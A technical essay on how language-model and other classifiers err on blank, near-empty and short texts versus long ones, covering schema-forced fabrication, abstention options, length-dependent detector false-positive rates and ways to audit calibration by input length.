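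Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding harms ordinary answers. Reddy and colleagues found that it often lowers accuracy because it forces a model to write punctuation and field names it would not have written at that point. Letting the model write a free draft first, and constraining only a second reply based on that draft, raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four datasets. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most such losses to differences between the prompts that researchers compared. They also prove that a constraint that permits the correct answer never lowers that answer's probability when the prompt and any prior reasoning are held fixed.

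The condition in the proof fails for blank texts. If the right response is to withhold a label and the list contains only departments, the constraint gives that response zero probability. Reddy and colleagues' method doesn't help either, because even when the model correctly writes in its draft that the message is empty, its final answer must still be a department.

### Forms filled in from empty input

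Many systems have the model return several fields at once in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A schema lists the fields and the values each may take. A field limited to a fixed list of values, such as a list of labels, is called an enum.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 returned an invoice with invented values when given empty or meaningless input in OpenAI's web playground. The prompt had told the model to extract invoice data and to leave all fields at their default values if it found nothing meaningful. The developer couldn't reproduce the result when running the same test through the API.

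This report is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 does this, because it is a single case and the cause of the difference is unknown. A reply in the thread pointed out that the output included the year 1970, a common default date in software, so the model may have partly followed the instruction. The reply also said that strict formatting had forced the model to fill in the form, and suggested a schema with two branches, one for the invoice and one for "insufficient_info".

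OpenAI's guide to structured outputs warns that the model can invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The guide advises developers to tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases, but an enum of three departments allows neither. The service has a separate field for refusals, which covers requests that the model declines for safety reasons.

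Some prompts tell models to supply values they can't find in the input. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to use the schema's default for a required field they can't extract, or the first listed value if an enum has no default. Under that rule, a ticket router with an alphabetical label list and no default would send every blank ticket to the first label, such as Account.

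A correctly formatted output is little evidence that its values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of the individual values wrong.

### Whether an "insufficient evidence" option helps

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much the output format contributes to invented answers by asking 13 models the same question in three formats. The inputs were social media posts with like and reply counts but without the text of the replies. The models had to describe the public reaction in free text, in JSON where every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

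| Model | Free text | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, the option solved the problem completely. The smaller open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always ignored it. Haiku's figure in the last column is 0% because it refused the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. This is the honest response, but a program that expects JSON would treat it as an error.

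Haiku could refuse because the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding, which makes a prose refusal impossible, and again permitted the option. In 40 trials each, none of the five used the option for the reaction's sentiment, themes or sample quote. Two did use it 12 times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it.

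A second test used support tickets with details such as priority and number of previous contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. Without the option, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, for example as "frustrated". It never invented a quote, because the quote field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. Label lists are therefore particularly risky, since the model can't add a disclaimer to a label.

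Usman counts every such sentiment as a fabrication, which is slightly too strict. A customer on a third contact about a high-priority problem may well be frustrated, and a classifier could justify that label by the base rate of frustration among such customers. The study recorded whether models answered but not how confident they were.

Instructions were unreliable too. Usman gave six models the schema with required fields and told them not to infer sentiment. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, invented a reaction as before. Phi-4, an open model that had almost always ignored the option, stopped inventing reactions completely. Each model had only ten trials.

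### When the correct answer is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues' medical test, described earlier, also shows how often models abstain when given the option. The test replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", so that was the only acceptable choice.

| Model | Chose to abstain | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 |
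| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.998 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.970 |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but was less confident. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 made up 18.6% of its replies, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o and 76.0% for Mistral. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' figures for Llama are inconsistent, because the share of confident wrong answers (82.8%) is larger than the share of all wrong answers (79.8%).

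The test removed the correct answer but left the question intact, so it is only indirect evidence about near-empty inputs. The wording of the "insufficient information" option may also have made models less likely to choose it. The questions usually contained enough information to work out the answer, which wasn't on the list, so "none of these" would have been more accurate. A model might abstain more often on a blank text, where "insufficient information" is true.

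### Overuse and wording

Models can also choose an abstention option for texts that do have a correct label. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to logic questions whose answer was always true or false. Three commercial models then chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one dataset.

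When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but declined to, though the result supports this only partly. Whether abstaining at 66% accuracy is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

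The same option had little effect on four-choice exam questions, where models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. The number of choices may not explain the difference, since logic puzzles often have "unknown" as a real answer, and both logic datasets include it as a label for other questions. A ticket router doesn't closely resemble either kind of test, so a developer has to measure how often the model overuses the option on tickets that contain a clear request.

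The wording of the abstention option hardly mattered in these tests. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked like "Unknown", and so did the random words "Cerulean" and "Triangular", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option within the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

Models differ widely in how often they choose such an option when it is correct. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models 300 mathematics problems in which "Something else" was the correct choice (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*). GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly in 80% of them but chose "Something else" in only 16.67%. GPT-4o chose it 97.67% of the time.

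A written definition can help when a category's name isn't enough. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) used an open Llama model to sort news reports of political violence into 12 categories. "Other" had the lowest F1 score, 0.404, and the next-lowest category had 0.597. F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to a category that are correct with the share of the category's true members that the model finds. Tai and Li explain that models can overuse or underuse a category defined mainly by what it excludes. They recommend stating when a category does apply, and on new texts their targeted revisions reduced the errors they had diagnosed.

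### Comparing the designs

The available designs differ in what they record about a blank ticket.

| Design | Meaning | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | The request is outside the listed departments | Mixes blank tickets with unusual requests |
| "None of these" | No listed department is right | Often false, since the sender may need Billing |
| "Not enough text" | The text doesn't settle the department | Models may ignore or overuse it |
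| Null | There is no label | Gives no reason |
| Sufficiency field, then label | Whether the text is enough, then the department | The model may add a label after answering "no" |

The labels "other" and "not enough text" should stay separate because they call for different responses. If a customer asks for a job reference, the message is clear but no department handles it, so an employee needs to read it. The right response to a blank ticket is to ask the customer to write again, which would be pointless for the job reference request. If the two share a label, a sudden rise in its count could mean either that customers have a new kind of request or that the contact form is broken.

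Merging blank inputs with "Other" also distorts statistics. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tickets concern billing, 350 concern something else and 50 are blank. Counting the blanks as "Other" puts the billing share at 60%, but the true share could be from 60% to 65%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting such a range, and warns that forcing unclear texts into a category can increase agreement between annotators while making the data less valid.

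Returning null avoids a false label, and OpenAI's service permits it even though every field must be present. Models don't always use it. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a test on handwritten forms, the best model recognized 93% of the empty fields and invented values for the other 7%. Software also has to distinguish a null from a field that the model left out. *ExtractBench* (2026) treats them as different states to separate invented values from omissions. An unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (2026) scores nulls and missing fields identically, but gives credit for a correct null.

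With a separate sufficiency field, the model records whether the text is enough to choose a department before it chooses one. The order matters because the model generates each field based on those before it. If the sufficiency field came last, the model would judge the text after writing a department such as "Billing". OpenAI's service produces fields in the order of the schema, so a developer can put the sufficiency field first.

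This design also keeps the two probabilities separate. In the example at the start of this section, the sufficiency field would be "yes" with a probability of 0.04, and Billing would have a probability of 0.75 given "yes". Their product is 0.03, which is the probability the model assigned to Billing before the restriction.

None of these studies tested the design directly, and Usman's results suggest that small open models might answer "yes" to everything. A model can also answer "no" and then fill in "Billing" because the schema requires a department. The software should discard the label in that case, or the schema can offer two branches, only one of which contains a department. OpenAI's service doesn't accept these branches at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put them inside a field.

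## How errors on short texts differ from errors on long ones

A support ticket that reads "hi, my account" doesn't contain enough information for a model to choose a department. A 2,000-word email thread about the same account may contain a clear refund request in its ninth paragraph, and the model can still send it to Technical. If the model mislabels both, it may be equally confident each time, but only the second error is a failure to use evidence in the text.

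Errors on long texts have several causes. The model may overlook the deciding passage, or irrelevant text may dilute its effect. Software may cut the text off before the passage begins. The model may also match a label to words that only look relevant, such as "error" in a complaint about an invoice. The cause determines what can repair the error:

| Cause of the error | More text | A better model | A human reader |
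|---|---|---|---|
| Short text without evidence | Helps if it supplies the missing fact | Helps little | Can't choose a label either, but can ask the sender |
| Evidence overlooked or diluted | Usually makes it worse | Helps | Can find the passage, but may overlook it too |
| Text cut off too early | Restores the evidence | Helps only if it accepts longer inputs | Can decide from the full text |
| False match in a long text | Adds chances for false matches | Helps | Can usually see that the words are irrelevant |

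### What repairs each kind of error

*Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) compared the effects of more text and a larger model on deciding whether newspaper articles concerned uncertainty about economic policy. With only the titles, BERT had an F1 score of 60.0 out of 100, Longformer (a model built for long documents) 57.1, and Llama 3.1 8B, by far the largest of the three, 56.1. With the first 2,048 tokens of each article, Longformer reached 76.7 and Llama 77.5. The titles evidently lacked information, and a larger model could not make up for it.

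Truncation had a similar effect. When Longformer received at most 256 tokens, its F1 score was 68 on the 986 longer articles and 81 on the 54 that fit. With limits of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, the gap shrank to between 2 and 5 points. This suggests that much of the gap at 256 tokens came from the missing text, although short articles may also differ in content, as Hartley notes.

More text helps only if the model can use it. When Hartley trained just the final layer of Longformer, F1 peaked at 67.2 with 128 tokens and fell to 62.5 with 2,048.

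The people who labeled the articles also recorded how certain they were. On articles they were certain about, replacing a keyword rule with Longformer cut the error rate from 38% to 18%. On articles they were unsure about, it fell only from 42% to 37%. Those articles were often borderline rather than short, but near-empty texts raise the same difficulty, because a better model can't recover a label that a careful reader couldn't determine.

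Some short texts do contain evidence that a weak method misses. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, inferred people's native languages from their English. The usual method asks a model to pick a language. Their method instead puts a sentence before the text, stating that its author's first language is, for example, Turkish, and measures how probable the text then becomes. With $c_\ell$ for the sentence that names language $\ell$, and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of the text, the score is

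$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell, x_{<t}).$$

The method picks the language with the highest score. It did better than asking the model directly at every length tested, from the first 50 words to the full text, with both a small and a large Llama model. Accuracy generally rose with length, often steeply between 50 and 150 words.

If the text is empty, the formula's sum has no terms, so every language scores zero. A ticket router built this way would score all departments equally for an empty string, although it could still score one higher for "N/A".

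### Evidence lost in long texts

Adding text can make a model fail to use evidence that it would otherwise use. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) measures this by surrounding the relevant text with up to 800 tokens of other material. The classifier's accuracy was 57% with 800 tokens of encyclopedia sentences and 42% with 800 tokens of text from other classification tasks, which looked more like its usual input.

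Training on short texts can make this problem worse. The same classifier labeled a set of positive and negative texts with 100% accuracy, but this fell to 84% when 300 tokens of neutral text were added. For a version fine-tuned on short texts, accuracy fell from 100% to 45%.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) explains why a small amount of misleading text can cause much of the damage. A language model uses softmax to divide its attention among the parts of an input. Suppose the relevant passage has a raw attention score of 9, a misleading passage on the same subject scores 8, and an irrelevant passage scores 1. One misleading passage then takes 27% of the attention, and ten take 79%. If five of the ten are removed, the other five still take 65%. By contrast, drawing half of the attention away from the relevant passage would take about 3,000 irrelevant ones.

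*MUDDLE* (2026) also cites earlier findings that models use evidence least reliably when it is in the middle of a long input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered the performance of five models by 13.9% to 85% even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It proposes having the model recite the evidence before answering, which turns a long task into a short one. This could help with the email thread but not with a blank ticket, which contains no evidence.

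### Why short texts give less stable scores

Research on detecting AI-generated text describes mathematically how length affects errors. A detector classifies a text as human-written or machine-written. Many detectors calculate a number for each token, such as its probability under a language model, and label the text machine-written if the average of these numbers exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels machine-written.

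Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyzed what happens when a developer sets the threshold on long texts and then applies it to short ones. Let $\phi_i$ be the number for token $i$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in human text. If the tokens are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of $n$ numbers has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

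$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\right) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the averages, is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. It doubles when the text shrinks from 200 tokens to 50. A few unusual words can move the average a long way in a short text, while in a long one they tend to balance out. Real tokens aren't independent, so Janga and Zhan replace $n$ with a smaller effective number, $\rho n$, but $\rho$ cancels out of the next formula.

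Suppose a threshold gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ on texts of $n_0$ tokens. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the threshold is $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard deviations above the human mean, where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is a standard value that depends only on $\alpha$. On shorter texts, the threshold is the same distance from the mean, but each standard deviation is larger. The false-positive rate at length $n$ is then

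$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value.

A threshold that 1% of human texts exceed at 200 tokens is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. At 50 tokens, $\sqrt{50/200}$ is 0.5, so the same threshold is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and about 12.2% of human texts exceed it. At 10 tokens, the formula gives 30.1%. Janga and Zhan's simulation gave 12.3% at 50 tokens and 29.5% at 10.

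As the length approaches zero, the formula approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss. For an empty text, the average is zero divided by zero, so the label depends on how the detector's code handles that case.

### Why two detectors err in opposite directions

The formula assumes that the average score for human text is the same at every length. Janga and Zhan tested this on human text from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, and on machine text from two open models. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, the Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 29.4% of human texts, while a detector based on log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%.

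Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Its average score for human text was 0.899 at every length, so the formula applies, and it predicts a rate of 36% at 10 tokens. A normal distribution fitted to the actual scores predicts 29%, which is very close to the measured rate.

The log-likelihood detector averages the logarithm of each token's probability under one model. It treats a higher average, which means more predictable text, as a sign of machine writing. For human text, the average was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, probably because a model has little context for predicting the first few words of a text and so gives them low probabilities. Binoculars may avoid this shift because the lack of context affects both of its models.

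When the mean changes with length, the false-positive rate depends on both the mean $\mu(n)$ and the standard deviation $s(n)$ of the averages:

$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau - \mu(n)}{s(n)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. For log-likelihood, the standard deviation was 0.42 at 200 tokens, so the threshold for a 5% rate is −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42, or about −2.77. At 10 tokens the standard deviation was 1.37, more than three times as large, but the human mean was now 2.71 below the threshold. That is about two standard deviations, which predicts a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

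The detector labels nearly every 10-token text as human, whoever wrote it, so the low rate doesn't mean that log-likelihood works well on short texts. The average for machine text also fell, to −5.35 at 10 tokens, and the same calculation suggests that only about 1% of machine texts would exceed the threshold.

### A separate threshold for each length

The developer of a detector can compare each text with human-written texts of similar length. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, introduced separate thresholds for different length bands after finding that detector scores rose with length. A single threshold could therefore miss short machine-written texts.

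Janga and Zhan use the same method. For each band, they set aside $m$ human texts and compare the new text's score $s(x)$ with theirs:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts scoring at least } s(x)}{m+1}.$$

The detector flags the text if $p(x)$ is at most 0.05. With 1,000 human texts in the band, this happens when at most 49 of them score as high as the new text. If the new text is also human and comes from the same mix of sources, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so the chance of a false positive is at most 5%. This holds even if the scores aren't normally distributed. The method needs at least 19 human texts per band for a 5% rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate.

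Across 300 random splits of the data, every detector had an average false-positive rate between 4.93% and 5.02% at every length. The length bands have to be narrow for short texts. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

The guarantee also applies only to the mix of sources as a whole. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from news. A company that receives tickets through both an app and email might need a separate threshold for each.

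Correcting the false-positive rate left the detectors unable to find most machine text:

| Tokens | False positives, Binoculars, 200-token threshold | False positives, log-likelihood, 200-token threshold | Machine texts detected, Binoculars, separate thresholds | Machine texts detected, log-likelihood, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
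| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood detected 3.7% of machine texts while flagging about 5% of human ones, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

Janga and Zhan add a rule for abstaining. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the system estimates the actual rate for each length band using texts known to be machine-written. If even the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is below that minimum, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the band. The decision depends on a text's length, not its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for the remaining texts.

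With a minimum detection rate of 80%, the system abstained for all three detectors at every length. With a minimum of 50%, it gave labels only for Binoculars, and only at 200 tokens. At 30%, it gave labels for all three detectors at 200 tokens and for none at shorter lengths.

A related formula estimates how much text a detector would need, assuming that the means and standard deviations per token stay constant. For log-likelihood at 200 tokens, the average scores of human and machine text were 0.46 apart, and the standard deviations were 0.42 for human text and 0.46 for machine text. To detect 80% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, the texts would have to be longer by a factor of

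$$\frac{(1.645 \times 0.42 + 0.842 \times 0.46)^2}{0.46^2} \approx 5.5,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for the two rates. That is 5.5 × 200, or about 1,100 tokens. Halving the gap between the averages would quadruple the required length. This is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at 200 tokens and the means weren't constant.

Declining to classify texts below a minimum length suits AI-text detection because each token adds a little evidence and no single word is decisive. The same rule can't be applied directly to ticket routing, because it would leave a ticket that says only "refund" unlabeled even though that word is enough to classify it.

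### When a detector learns that short means machine-written

Detectors trained on labeled texts can also fail on short texts. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained a small language model to detect AI-generated Kazakh. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 7.6% of full-length human-written passages as AI-generated, and 24.4% of the same passages when cut to their first 50 words.

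The training data partly explains the increase. Of the machine texts, 18.5% had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so the detector could learn that short texts tend to be machine-written. When Ozaman added training texts from two more AI models, one of which usually wrote short texts, the share of 50-word human excerpts that the detector flagged rose to 82.2%.

A text's shortness, like blankness, can be real evidence of its class, but here it reflected how the dataset was built. Ozaman's prompts specified 150 to 250 words, and nearly all the human passages had between 120 and 320. A router could learn a similar false rule if most of the short tickets in its training data happened to be about billing.

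Ozaman reduced false positives on short texts by shortening some of the training texts and setting different thresholds for different lengths. The detector then flagged 1.3% of the 50-word human excerpts, but it detected only 67.3% of the machine-written ones, down from 99.5% for the original detector. Most of the drop in false positives came from the separate thresholds.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, also found that errors were more common among shorter texts. Human-written texts that their detector wrongly flagged as AI-generated averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it labeled correctly. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words. The researchers recommend a minimum text length.

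The figures don't show that length itself caused the errors. The detector relied heavily on the number of paragraphs, and the human texts it wrongly flagged typically had one paragraph, while those it labeled correctly typically had 17. It also flagged about three-quarters of all human texts, so its errors weren't limited to short ones.

### False matches in longer texts

Longer texts can also produce more false positives. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to identify features such as dancing, purification or psychological discomfort in 567 descriptions of rituals, which ranged from 43 to 8,924 words.

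When a feature was absent, longer descriptions made the models more likely to report it anyway. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the length cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42%. For example, a model that correctly rejects 90% of absent features and wrongly reports 10% has odds of 9 to 1. A 42% cut lowers those odds to 5.2 to 1, which raises the false positive rate from 10% to about 16%.

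Longer descriptions slightly helped the models find features that were present, raising the odds by 8% for the same increase in length. Goodall and colleagues suggest that more text contains both more real clues and more chances for false matches.

The difference from the AI-text detectors comes from how each system combines evidence. A detector that averages over a text becomes more stable as the text grows, while a classifier that looks for any sign of a feature has more chances to find a false match. If each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one is 5% in a text of five paragraphs and 39% in a text of 50.

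On six features of synchronized behavior, such as singing in unison, human coders wrongly marked an absent feature as present only 4% of the time on average, but they missed 51% of the features that were present. Most of the models had higher false-positive rates than the human coders, and the smallest Llama marked nearly every absent feature as present.

### Tasks where length matters less

In some tasks, length is almost unrelated to errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested four small open models on sorting reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, riots and protests. The correlation between a report's length and whether the model misclassified it was below 0.06 in absolute value for every model and country.

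Muki and Owolabi's figures don't support the loss of performance they describe on longer reports. Differences between short, medium and long reports were mostly within two or three percentage points and went in both directions. The longest reports had fewer errors, but there were only 17 of them for Nigeria and two for Cameroon. Each report describes a particular event, so even a short one probably states the fact that decides its category.

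The effect can also differ between tasks on similar material. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tests how transcription errors affect the classification of ancient Greek papyri, using a simple statistical classifier instead of a language model. When sorting papyri by type, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.92 on texts under 100 letters and 0.91 on longer ones. When separating everyday documents from literature, it scored 0.83 on the short texts and 0.92 on the longer ones.

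Character errors lowered the classifier's score more on short texts than on long ones, even where both were equally easy to classify. With errors in 10% of the characters, the classifier kept 89% of its score on the short papyri in the first task and 98% on the longer ones. A typing error in a one-word ticket may destroy all the evidence for its class, whereas a long text usually repeats its evidence in different words.

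### Low accuracy and overconfidence

A classifier can be inaccurate on short texts without being overconfident. Suppose a ticket router classifies 40% of one-word tickets and 90% of long ones correctly. If its confidence is 0.40 on each one-word ticket and 0.90 on each long one, it is calibrated on both. If its confidence is 0.91 on every ticket, that confidence is 51 percentage points too high on one-word tickets and one point too high on long ones.

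Low accuracy and overconfidence need different fixes. Janga and Zhan's separate thresholds restored the intended false positive rate but didn't add the evidence needed to detect machine text. A company can train its router to report 0.40 confidence on one-word tickets, but to raise accuracy it usually has to get more information from the customer. On a long ticket, a better model might find the right label, so lowering confidence is only a partial solution.

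A model's confidence can vary with how clear a text is. In Hartley's tests, Longformer's probabilities were closer to 0.5 on articles where people were unsure and closer to 0 or 1 where they were certain. The model was trained on thousands of human labels, including many for articles the labelers were unsure about, which may have helped. A router trained only on clear tickets wouldn't have that advantage.

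Models aren't necessarily less confident on short texts. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a collection of exam questions in Greek, compares the length of each question with the average confidence of several open models and finds almost no correlation. This is reasonable because a short exam question can be as complete as a long one. The same result on support tickets would be a warning sign if short tickets often lacked the information needed to choose a department.

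Models can also be overconfident on longer texts. Goodall and colleagues asked some models to label each ritual ten times. When more than 90% of a model's answers agreed, the label was right only 81% of the time. Muki and Owolabi also found their models generally overconfident about conflict reports. Neither study broke these results down by length, so they don't show whether the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the shortest texts.

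## Finding confident errors on near-empty inputs in a deployed classifier

Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 inputs, of which 50 are blank, and it labels every blank one wrongly with a confidence of 0.95. As in the earlier router example, the overall scores hardly reveal this: accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, and the expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes. Write $a_i$ for 1 if label $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c_i$ for its confidence. The formula for ECE then becomes

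$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(a_i - c_i)\Bigr|.$$

Each blank input adds −0.95 to the sum for its bin, so all 50 together can raise the ECE by at most 50 × 0.95 / 10,000, or about 0.005.

The errors can even lower the ECE. Suppose the same bin also holds 4,000 ordinary inputs labeled with 0.95 confidence, and 96% of those labels are right. The classifier is slightly underconfident on these inputs, which alone would add 0.004 to the ECE. Including the 50 blank errors reduces the bin's contribution to 0.00075, because overconfidence on the blank inputs offsets underconfidence on the ordinary ones.

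### Reporting by length and by kind of input

A company can find these errors by reporting results separately for each kind of input (blank, placeholder, single word, fragment, ordinary text) and for each range of lengths. It needs both breakdowns because grouping by length alone puts "refund" and "ok" together, and grouping by kind alone can hide a gradual rise in errors as ordinary texts get shorter. For each group, the useful figures are the number of inputs, the share that received a substantive label, the average confidence and, where the correct labels are known, the accuracy.

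Fifty empty tickets test a deterministic classifier only once, because it returns the same output for all of them. The company needs the ticket count to estimate how many customers the error affects, but it should also count distinct strings. Treating related inputs as independent can make chance differences look real. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* compares two versions of a classifier on 7,080 requests built from only 177 short texts. One version was 1.9 percentage points more accurate, and a test that treated the requests as independent gave a p-value of 0.003. An analysis that accounted for the repeated texts gave a 95% interval of −4.4 to +9.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

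Labels assigned by a rule also need a separate row. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes software that sorts pieces of scanned newspaper pages into categories. Its text classifier's average confidence for "Empty" is 1.000 only because a rule assigns that label to every piece without readable text. The image classifier learned "Empty" from examples, and its average confidence for that label is 0.679, the lowest of its seven categories.

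### A test set of near-empty inputs

Live traffic may contain too few near-empty inputs of some kinds to measure anything, so a developer also needs a test set. This one is for a ticket router:

| Group | Examples | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Blank inputs | Empty string, one space, three line breaks, "..." | No label, or the known rates for blank tickets |
| Placeholders | "N/A", "null", "None", "no message" | No label, or the known rates for that placeholder |
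| Fragments | "hi, my account", "I was trying to", "qwerty" | No label, or probabilities that match real outcomes |
| Shortened real texts | A ticket cut to half, a quarter and a tenth of its words | The original label until readers can no longer choose one |
| Short decisive texts | "refund", "can't log in" | The right label, with high confidence |

The last group is a control. Without it, a router that refused every text under five words would get a perfect score.

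A test should include random characters as well as blank inputs, because a model can treat the two differently. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes a model that scored tissue images for nine classes. With one prompt format, the model returned nine zeros for a blank image but gave usable scores for random noise as often as usual. A developer who tested only the blank image would have concluded that the model recognizes uninformative input.

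For the shortened texts, the simplest method is to cut words from the end, which imitates a message sent too early. Input reduction, described earlier, would exaggerate how often an ordinary fragment gets a confident label. These invented results show what a failure would look like:

| Text | Readers who choose Billing | Router's output |
|---|---|---|
| "I was charged twice for my March invoice" | 10 of 10 | Billing, 0.97 |
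| "I was charged twice" | 10 of 10 | Billing, 0.96 |
| "I was" | 0 of 10 | Billing, 0.93 |
| Empty string | 0 of 10 | Billing, 0.91 |

The readers stop choosing a label once the decisive words are gone, but the router's confidence hardly changes.

A handwritten test set contains only the failures its author thought of. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead used a search to generate texts that the model gave a chosen score, and then had people read them. They tested a sentiment classifier that was 91% accurate on its usual test. From the texts of 10 and 66 tokens that it scored as strongly positive, they found that it relied on certain positive words and largely ignored grammar and sentence structure. This method doesn't measure how often real users trigger the errors it finds.

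### What to record

For each test input, the developer should save the exact string before and after any cleaning, the complete prompt, the model's raw reply, the chosen label and the probability of every label. It also helps to save the versions of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software and, for prompted models, the total probability of the permitted labels before rescaling.

A field named "confidence" may not contain a probability. Jev, a commercial classifier from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each of $K$ labels along with a separate confidence score. According to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), that score is

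$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

This score is 0 when all labels are equally likely and 1 when one label has all the probability. With three labels, a top probability of 0.91 gives a score of 0.865. A company that compared this score with another system's top probability would wrongly conclude that Jev was less confident.

In the forum thread *NLU detects random input with wrong intent and high confidence*, a user of the chatbot toolkit Rasa reported that it assigned intents (categories of request) to "???" and "qwerty" with a confidence of 0.7–0.8. A maintainer installed the same version from scratch and got no intent and a confidence of 0.0 for both strings. The thread doesn't establish the cause. The user also mentioned that a lone full stop matched an intent, and that the training examples for every intent ended with a full stop. Rasa withheld an intent only if an input contained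 nothing from the training vocabulary, so punctuation in the training examples may have been enough to defeat this check.

### Reference labels when readers can't choose

Several people can label each text, with "can't tell" as an extra option. If most of them choose "can't tell", the classifier should usually abstain. These labels show whether the text contains enough evidence to classify it, but the company has to ask the customers to find out which department they needed.

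Complete past tickets can show how confident a classifier should be on a ticket that was cut short. Suppose 400 past tickets begin with "I was trying to" and 240 of them were technical. If customers are equally likely to send a message too early whichever department it concerns, the right probability of Technical for that fragment is 60%. A router that returns "Technical, 0.60" is then calibrated, even though no reader could tell the correct label from those words.

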